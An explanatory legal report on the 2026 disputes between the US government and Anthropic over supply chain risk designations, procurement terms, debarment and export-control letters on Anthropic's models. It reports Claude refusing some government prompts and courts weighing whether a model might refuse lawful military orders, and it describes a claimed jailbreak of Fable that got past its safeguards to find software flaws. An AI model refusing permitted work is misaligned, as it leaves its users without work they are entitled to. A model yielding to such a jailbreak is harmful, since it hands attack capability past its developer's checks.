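Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that judges may review national security decisions. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to a practical problem, the uncertainty that a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to insist on the "any lawful use" term, which Lin did not stop it from doing. Section 3252 requires the Department to call the vendor an adversary, and the uncertainty is a weaker reason for that.

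#### The missing steps

Lin also found that the Department had not followed the procedure. Hegseth wrote the required sentence about less intrusive measures but gave no analysis. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and left out the required discussion of alternatives.

Under the Department's rule, the risk assessment should have come from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks. Lin answered that nobody had amended the rule, and that Michael did not claim the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

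The government argued that these errors were harmless, because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had asked for nothing more. A court can excuse an error only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. Lin would not assume that, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information and nobody could know what Congress would have done after a proper briefing.

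This is the safest part of Lin's ruling, since it does not depend on any view about military risk or the word "adversary". It is also the easiest for the Department to overcome, because officials could write a real analysis of the alternatives, get the right under secretary to assess the risk, and issue the designation again. They would still have to overcome her reading of "adversary".

#### Why the decision was arbitrary

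The designation also failed the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Lin found that the Department had apparently ignored the less intrusive measures, and that its explanation was implausible and contrary to the evidence. She also concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, found afterwards to justify a decision made for some other reason.

She relied partly on the dates. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification by the next business day, and the formal designation came a day later. The only earlier document was a contractor's preliminary report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of those risks. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), where the Supreme Court let an agency reach a conclusion it had favoured from the start. But that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied.

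The government's explanation had also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he mentioned only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that access to an installed model was "not DoW's true concern". The department had abandoned its most alarming original reason, rather than just refining its reasons as an agency may do when it learns more.

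In court, the government also cited as a sign of hostility a message to Anthropic's staff, which the press later obtained, in which Amodei accused the Department of telling "straight up lies". But officials probably could not have known about the message when Hegseth signed the determination, because the government's own index dates the article about it to 4 March, the day after he signed.

Lin counted Michael's friendly email of 4 March as further evidence of pretext, although she said her conclusion did not depend on it. She made a similar point about Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The White House discussed working with the company on it in April, and the National Security Agency was using it, according to news reports. The government did not explain why it would seek such help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

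This evidence is strong, though some of it is weaker than the rest. The government is large, so one office may want a product that another distrusts. It is harder to explain how the same under secretary could believe, in the same week, that Anthropic might sabotage a war and that he should finish a contract with it.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling on Section 4713

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority rejected Anthropic's statutory and constitutional claims.

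#### Why the majority did not require a bad motive

Anthropic had argued that a supplier without ill intent cannot be a supply chain risk under Section 4713. According to CCIA, the two judges in the majority responded by giving two verbs in the definition their neutral dictionary meanings. They read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow".

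Under these definitions, Anthropic controls Claude's design because it trains the model. It trains Claude partly to refuse certain requests, and refusing a request counts as declining to provide a function. What mattered to the majority was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Several things support this reading. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and courts usually assume that a change of wording has a purpose. The newer law also uses the verb "manipulate" where Section 3252 says "otherwise subvert". A customer may also not care whether a spy or a conscientious engineer designed a system that refuses an order in combat, because the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger either way.

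#### Why the majority found the Department's fear reasonable

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The court began with how Anthropic makes the model. The company has blocked Claude from tasks such as making chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a document of principles and values that it calls a constitution. Amodei has written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality".

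The judges also wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. These occasions probably include one in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Finally, they wrote that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure that Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

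Courts give the government more deference when a case depends on a judgment about national security, and the majority did so here. According to Bloomberg, Katsas had worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

The argument is more plausible than the one Lin rejected because it does not assume a plot. Anthropic openly shapes what Claude will do, holds firm views about two military uses, and might train those views into a future model. But there is a gap in the evidence. The two limits in dispute were contract terms, and it was undisputed in California that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. The refusals at the disease agency came from a commercial model with safeguards that Claude Gov partly lacks, and the agency did not suspect malice. To conclude from these facts that there was a danger in wartime,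 the Department had to predict that Claude Gov would refuse lawful military orders and that the Department's own tests would not reveal this in advance.

A further difficulty is that other leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If such training is enough to meet the definition, their products meet it too. Anthropic differs from them because it refused the contract term, and the majority itself gave that refusal as the reason for the exclusion.

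#### Henderson's dissent

According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history, and reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

The verbs in the list give this reading some support. Congress named sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function and extracting data before adding "or otherwise manipulate". Lawyers commonly read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind of thing. Under a rule against "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" a referee, for example, players can probably still shake the referee's hand. Extracting data is less clearly malicious than the other acts, though in a law about threats to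 national security it most naturally suggests theft.

Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. She wrote that under the Secretary's definition, which she called "sterilized", a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce a contract restriction that the Department finds unreasonable.

Software vendors routinely cap the number of users, forbid copying, or cut off customers who don't pay. Each of these restrictions controls a product so as to decline some function, so on the majority's reading, nearly every commercial licence seems to meet the definition. The agency head must still make the two written findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures. But if the definition excludes almost nobody, only those findings limit whom the agency can designate, and courts review them with deference.

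Frazier (2026) makes a related objection in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat. The majority could answer that Congress enacted the statute's text, not a committee report. On this question Henderson probably has the better argument, because her reading explains why Congress wrote "sabotage" and "maliciously". If any deliberate control of a product's functions is enough, those words add very little.

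### Whether the two rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the laws do not have to conflict, because Section 3252's definition requires an adversary and Section 4713's does not. A court could agree with Lin that Anthropic was no adversary and with Katsas that Section 4713 does not require one. The D.C. Circuit's method would also be hard to apply to Section 3252, since "subvert" has no neutral meaning comparable to "arrange" or "control".

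The courts also considered different dangers. Lin asked whether the Department had any reason to expect secret sabotage, the danger the government cited when it defended the designation before her. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Department could reasonably doubt that Claude would do as it was told. A supplier with no plan to sabotage anything can still sell a product that refuses orders, so the answer to the first question can be "no" even if the answer to the second is "yes".

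But the laws' different definitions do not fully explain the difference between the rulings. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, both supported by Michael's memorandum. Lin found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the real purpose was to punish a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. These findings can't both be right about Hegseth's main reason. Even with different statutory wording, it would be difficult to explain how his concern about Claude's reliability could be sincere under Section 4713 but contrived under Section 3252.

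The courts also weighed some of the same events differently. Lin thought the episode at the disease agency was unimportant because Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it, and she noted that Amodei had cleared up the question about the military operation. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals and the dispute over the operation in the Department's favor. The difference is partly due to deference, since a judge who asks only whether officials had a reasonable basis for concern will accept weaker evidence than one who has found signs of bad faith.

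Neither court has authority over the other, so both rulings can stand for now. The government's victory matters more for Anthropic's business with the Department, because Section 4713 covers nearly all the technology the Department buys. The California ruling matters more for the company's dealings with everyone else, because it struck down the ban on contractors' private business with it and set aside the orders of several civilian agencies.

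### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit appeal

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, earlier D.C. Circuit decisions and Lin's order. It wrote that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Section 4713 requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

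The court had apparently not acted on the petition by 20 November. Morse expects a full rehearing because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split vote and the breadth of the majority's definition make a rehearing more likely here than in most cases.

On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. At both sides' request, the court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, Lin decided the whole case and found a permanent injunction justified. An appeal against a preliminary injunction ordinarily becomes moot once a permanent one replaces it, so the government would normally have to appeal the August ruling to contest her reading of Section 3252.

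## Refusing to buy, and setting the terms of purchase

The Department of War could simply have stopped buying Claude. Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction in the Northern District of California did not require the Department to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from switching to another developer. Her August ruling left agencies free to end their contracts with the company by lawful means. Refusing to buy is the executive's widest power over an AI company, because officials can use it without finding that the company is dangerous or has done anything wrong.

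### Ending a contract

The simplest method is to let a contract run out. Many federal contracts cover one year and give the government an option, but no duty, to extend them. An agency that doesn't want to wait can terminate a contract for convenience. The standard clause lets it end the work whenever that suits the government, even if the contractor has performed perfectly. The agency pays for the work done so far and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. A contractor can sue, alleging bad faith, but judges presume that officials act in good faith, and such suits rarely succeed. The administration has proposed new rules on terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*, so some details may change.

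A contractor can't easily walk away from a government contract. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the usual disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while it argues with the government about the contract. Officials also report on its performance at least once a year, and other officials read those reports when they award new work. A company that walks out may therefore breach its contract and hurt its chances of winning another.

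Trope's main example is Google's work on Project Maven, a military contract for software that identified objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it. Google's managers did not cancel it, but they later chose not to seek follow-on contracts, and the chief executive said the company was not developing AI for use in weapons. This refusal was broader than Anthropic's two limits. Over the next three years, Google still won defense and intelligence work, including software to detect corrosion on Navy ships and part of a large CIA cloud contract.

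Congress requires agencies to hold open competitions for most purchases and to impose restrictive conditions only as far as their needs justify, and a losing bidder can protest. But an agency can usually find a need that justifies the condition it wants. By including that condition in its request for bids, the agency can exclude every company that won't accept it without naming any of them.

### The "any lawful use" term

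Hegseth did this for the whole Department in January 2026 with an instruction on AI contracts, and gave his acquisition officials 180 days to carry it out. The instruction appears in a subsection subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

A supplier that accepts the term gives up its contractual right to object to a lawful use, but it does not promise that its product will work for that use. A model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them after the developer signs, unless the contract also sets a performance requirement. The term would have removed both of the limits in dispute with Anthropic, because they existed only in writing, but it would not by itself have settled the Department's later complaint that Claude might refuse orders.

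No law requires an AI company to accept the term, and a company that declines can still sell to everyone else. The term works as a form of regulation because the customer is so large and every contract includes it. A developer could once have relaxed its limits for one project and kept them for another. Under a uniform term, a developer that wants to keep even one limit has to give up the Department's business or obtain an exception. It also has to expect rivals to sign. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department at about the time Anthropic lost its own.

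Vendors may still be able to negotiate some protection. According to a message Amodei sent to his staff, OpenAI and the Department had said their deal included a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the business, so his opinion is not strong evidence that the safeguards were worthless.

The instruction has survived both lawsuits, and Lin did not rule on the term itself. Trope thinks the Department undermined its own purchasing strategy. In August 2025 it published a detailed guide to obtaining the licence rights it needs for AI systems, and within months it was threatening a key supplier. But this criticism is about how the Department bargained, which doesn't affect whether the term is lawful.

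### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The civilian side of the government has its own conditions, including some on the content of a model's answers. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is that a model's answers should be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and should indicate any uncertainty. The second is that the model should be politically neutral, so its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology.

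In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, followed with guidance directing agencies to write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. A vendor can show compliance largely through documents, such as its usage policy and a description of how it built and tested the model. The order directs the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring companies to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

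The order does not limit what a developer may sell to the public, but it could affect public products indirectly, depending on how developers respond. Training a large model is expensive, so a company might train a single model that satisfies the government and sell it to everyone. It could instead give federal users a version with different instructions, which costs far less than training a second model and leaves the public product unchanged.

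A government has good reason to want accurate answers from software that helps its staff decide on benefits or summarise research, but it is hard to judge what counts as ideological. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), a report for the news site FedScoop. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that agencies should check models for bias, but fears that officials could call content ideological as a pretext for dropping a vendor. The executive order was still in force in October 2026.

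### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, so its standard terms affect many purchases besides its own. In March 2026, a week after the government broke with Anthropic, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities.

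That draft contained a civilian version of the "any lawful use" term. According to Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, the contractor would have granted an irrevocable licence to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including vendors' safety policies. The draft also restricted refusals by the model. Gibson Dunn notes in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) that developers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights. The firm concluded that GSA was targeting refusals added when the model runs, for example by a filter, but thought the distinction might be slight in practice. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from a filter or from training.

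A purchase condition can put pressure on an AI developer that has no contract with the government, because many companies that sell AI tools to the government don't make the underlying model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier met every part of the clause, even though it buys access to the model on standard online terms that it can't negotiate.

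GSA narrowed the clause after companies objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, does not list the broad licence among the terms of the version GSA issued at the end of September.

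The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone too. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users want facts. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful or less restrained by safety guardrails. But GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must still supply on request documents and testing methods related to the principles.

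GSA softened the standard but gave the government more freedom to act on it. The June version would have let the government suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems, whereas the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". But a vendor that loses an order for cause owes no more than 25 per cent of the order's value towards the cost of removing its system.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations across a group of contracts. GSA can therefore use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking, which involves public comment, although it had already taken two rounds of comments on drafts. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November. The clause covers products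 in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not tools that a contractor uses only internally. It overrides any conflicting terms of service.

### Suspension and debarment

An official who wants to keep a company out of all federal contracts, and not just the next one, ordinarily has to suspend or debar it. The procedure is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for purchasing. Officials may use it only to protect the government, never to punish. A debarment goes through these steps:

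1. **Grounds.** The official needs a cause on the regulation's list. Examples are a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, a serious violation of a government contract, and unpaid federal taxes. A final category covers anything else serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can rely on it to perform honestly and competently. Without a conviction or judgment, the official must show that the cause more likely than not exists.
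2. **Notice.** The official writes to the company, proposes debarment and gives reasons specific enough to answer. From this point agencies across the executive branch stop awarding it new contracts.
3. **Response.** The company has 30 days to reply in writing, in person or through a lawyer. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or judgment, it gets a hearing where it can present witnesses and question the agency's.
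4. **Decision.** The official can decline to debar even when a cause exists, for example because the company has dismissed the people responsible and changed its controls.
5. **Duration.** The period should fit the seriousness of the cause and generally should not exceed three years. The company can ask the official to shorten it.

Suspension is the faster, temporary version, used while the government investigates or prosecutes. It requires only "adequate evidence" and an immediate need, and takes effect at once. The company then gets notice of the reasons and 30 days to respond. A suspension ends after 12 months if nobody has started legal proceedings, or after 18 months if the Justice Department asks for more time.

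Like a supply chain designation, the ordinary procedure can therefore hurt a company before anyone hears its side. But under the ordinary procedure, the company learns the accusation at the start, can contest it within weeks, and knows roughly when the exclusion will end.

Exclusion also has gaps. An agency can let a debarred company finish its existing contracts. Other contractors cannot give the company subcontracts above $45,000 without a compelling reason, but this rule does not cover off-the-shelf commercial products. An ordinary Claude subscription might well count as one. That gives some support to the Department's argument that normal procurement rules would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' work.

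### How agencies carried out the Presidential Directive

The Presidential Directive followed none of these steps. The President cited no cause from the regulation and gave Anthropic no chance to respond. The directive also went further than a debarment, since the President wrote that the government would not do business with the company "again".

Agencies began to comply the same day, according to records filed in the Northern District of California. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and announced that it "stands with the President". Six months earlier, GSA and Anthropic had announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, "[p]er POTUS".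 On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. An agency with that job could have had its own security reasons. It is harder to think of a security reason for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies and announced its decision on X. The agencies also responded so quickly that it is unlikely each had reviewed its own use of Claude and decided it could do without it.

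### Whether dropping a product can be a "sanction"

Anthropic challenged these decisions under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), a provision of the APA that bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The government replied that choosing among optional AI models is neither a sanction nor an order, and that the agencies had not taken final action that a court could review.

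The government's position makes sense as a general rule, because agencies change software all the time and few people would want a federal lawsuit whenever one cancels a subscription. Lin decided that this case was different. Agency after agency had said it was carrying out the President's instruction, and the decisions had immediate legal consequences, because Anthropic lost each agency as a customer and could not seek its business in future. Since she had found the Presidential Directive unconstitutional, the orders that carried it out were not "authorized by law".

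Nine agencies lost on this claim: the Departments of War, State, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury, plus GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Five others won because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, had suspended access only "until further guidance". Winning this claim made little practical difference to the five, because Lin ruled against them on free speech and due process.

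Her reasoning on § 558(b) depends heavily on those constitutional rulings. She held that agencies could not stop using a product as a way to carry out an unconstitutional punishment, not that they lack the power to stop using it. If an appeals court disagreed that the punishment was unconstitutional, it would probably overturn most of the § 558(b) ruling too.

### The same refusal in three forms

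Suppose a developer sells a search assistant to the Department of Agriculture for $2 million a year and to other agencies for $30 million. When the Agriculture contract comes up for renewal, the department asks for an "any lawful use" term. The developer refuses because it wants to keep its rule against using the product to track individuals.

If the department lets the contract expire, the developer loses $2 million a year. The department can do this without a formal finding or a hearing, and the developer can still bid for the department's next contract or keep selling to everyone else. The developer would have little basis for a lawsuit unless it could show that the department acted for a forbidden reason, such as punishing the developer for its public statements.

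If the department proposes debarment, the developer can't win new contracts anywhere in the executive branch while the case is open. As existing contracts expire, it may also lose much of the other $30 million for perhaps three years. But the official would need a cause for debarment. Turning down a term in a future contract doesn't violate the present one, so only the final category on the list could apply, and it is hard to see how an open refusal makes a company dishonest or incompetent. The developer could make this argument within 30 days, which would probably end the case.

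If the President orders every agency to stop using the product, the developer loses all $32 million at once, with no end date. The other agencies may never have asked for the term, and some may have no use for the tracking in dispute, but nobody has to explain why those agencies should stop buying. On Lin's reasoning, the developer could win by proving that the President was punishing its speech, but a claim only that he had exceeded his powers might well fail, as Anthropic's did.

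The legal risk to the government depends partly on how openly it acts. Officials could cause the same $32 million loss by quietly letting each contract expire. Courts recognise a claim of *de facto* debarment, in which an agency shuts a company out without following the formal procedure, but the company has to prove that the separate refusals amount to an exclusion. Anthropic could prove this easily because the President and the agencies had announced what they were doing.

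## Export control letters to AI developers

Besides refusing to buy from a developer, the government can use export law to restrict the developer's sales to others. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which says that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. In June 2026 Commerce sent one to Anthropic about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and within hours the company had switched both off for all customers worldwide.

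### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department its power over civilian exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter can usually look up its product on a published list to see which destinations require a licence. Other requirements depend on who will use the product and for what, and BIS can't foresee every suspicious buyer. Several sections of the EAR therefore let BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports, even of unlisted products, for example because a foreign army might obtain them.

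ECRA lets Commerce skip the public comment that rulemaking normally involves, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A letter can also be confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so a company's customers and competitors may not know about the requirement.

The regulations cover more than shipping goods abroad:

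- An export sends an item out of the United States, including electronically.
- A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes its user or its use within a foreign country.
- A deemed export releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

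For example, a California firm that shows controlled manufacturing instructions to a German engineer on a work visa has exported them to Germany, even if she never leaves the building.

A company that receives a letter can't make the export without a licence, but it can apply for one, so the letter is not formally a ban. The application names the item, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS consults other departments, such as Defense and State. The regulations generally give the government 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, though this period can be paused. BIS processed applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026 than before, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

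Few developers would ignore a letter and argue about it later, even if they thought Commerce had misread the law, because the penalties are large. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties don't require wilfulness and can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay that maximum, about $252 million, over unlicensed reexports from South Korea. Miller Chevalier reports that, according to BIS, the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to decide whether the equipment counted as American.

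### The chip letters and the revenue-sharing arrangement

Commerce had earlier sent such letters to the AI industry about chips. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips. It required Nvidia to get a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors that the requirement could affect about $400 million of sales it had expected that quarter. The letters filled the gap for about six weeks, until Commerce published a general rule on advanced chips in October.

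In April 2025 Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to comply with existing rules for China. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. AMD's MI308 faced the same requirement. In May Commerce sent letters to makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them in early July after a trade understanding with China.

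The government also eased the chip restrictions. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20. In return, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

This arrangement had obvious legal problems. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and ECRA bars Commerce from charging a fee for considering a licence application. A payment made to get a licence looks a lot like a fee for one, although the government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay. Neither company had much reason to challenge the arrangement in court, because keeping 85 per cent of the revenue from a sale was better than losing the sale. Later that August, Nvidia reported that the government had not published a regulation putting the arrangement into effect.

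The administration used a different method for the H200, a more powerful chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began to review applications case by case. The chips would first enter the United States for laboratory testing and would presumably be subject to a 25 per cent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes, at least formally, even if the chips are imported only to be re-exported.

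The chip letters are good precedent for the procedure that Commerce used against Anthropic, but weaker precedent for what the department tried to control. They covered physical goods shipped to named countries, and nobody doubted that shipping a chip to China was an export. The revenue-sharing arrangement shows how much bargaining power Commerce has once a company needs its permission.

### The June 2026 shutdown

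Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, so the company limited access to selected customers. It released Fable, a version with safeguards against such uses, to the public.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "until further notice". Anthropic could not let any foreign national, including its own employees, use the models anywhere in the world without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by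 News Times.

Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and one mistake could be a violation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was removing both models for everyone "to ensure compliance". Its older models stayed available.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. They asked what evidence he had, whether other developers' models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked who in the administration would decide, which Commerce's publications had not made obvious. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

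Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks with Anthropic. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations on an attached list, or to let its own and the partners' foreign employees use it. The original licence requirement still applied to Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also recorded, without details, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

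Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored public access to Fable the same day, after an 18-day shutdown.

During those two weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had to satisfy the department that could let it sell the models again. Neither side published the terms, so it's hard to know whether Anthropic's commitment was a sensible security measure, a concession it made to get its product back, or both.

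### The government's reasons and the experts' objections

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of its reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

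On this account, the letter was a last resort. If the jailbreak gave the public access to Mythos's full ability to attack computer systems, every day of delay mattered, and officials could not reasonably wait months for a new rule. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic said it had seen nothing so serious. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this technique from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.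 It said no tester had found one in Fable, though it expected someone eventually would.

More than a hundred security experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that many of the signatories regularly used other models for the same work. They also said that Chinese models were only months behind, and that taking away a strong defensive tool could therefore help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

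The dispute is partly about how to interpret a model's behaviour, because someone who asks it to find flaws in a program may want to repair them or to break in, and the model's answer may be identical. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". This counts against treating the demonstration as a cyber weapon, but it doesn't prove that the jailbreak was harmless, since an attacker could ask those questions too.

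Anthropic wanted its models back, and some signatories probably used them. But the government never published its evidence, lifted the requirement within three weeks, and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Those facts make the danger look smaller than Sacks described, although Anthropic may have improved its safeguards in the meantime. Hegseth weakened the government's case that its motive was purely technical when he celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

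### Section 4817 and emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress wanted Commerce to be able to control new technologies before they appeared on any list. The provision allows interim controls and explicitly includes telling a company that it needs a licence as an example, which gives Commerce very clear statutory authority to use a letter instead of a public rule.

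The difficult step comes before the letter, when the government must identify the technology through a process that involves several departments and a period for public comment. The departments must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in America, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The experts' claims about Chinese models are directly relevant to these questions.

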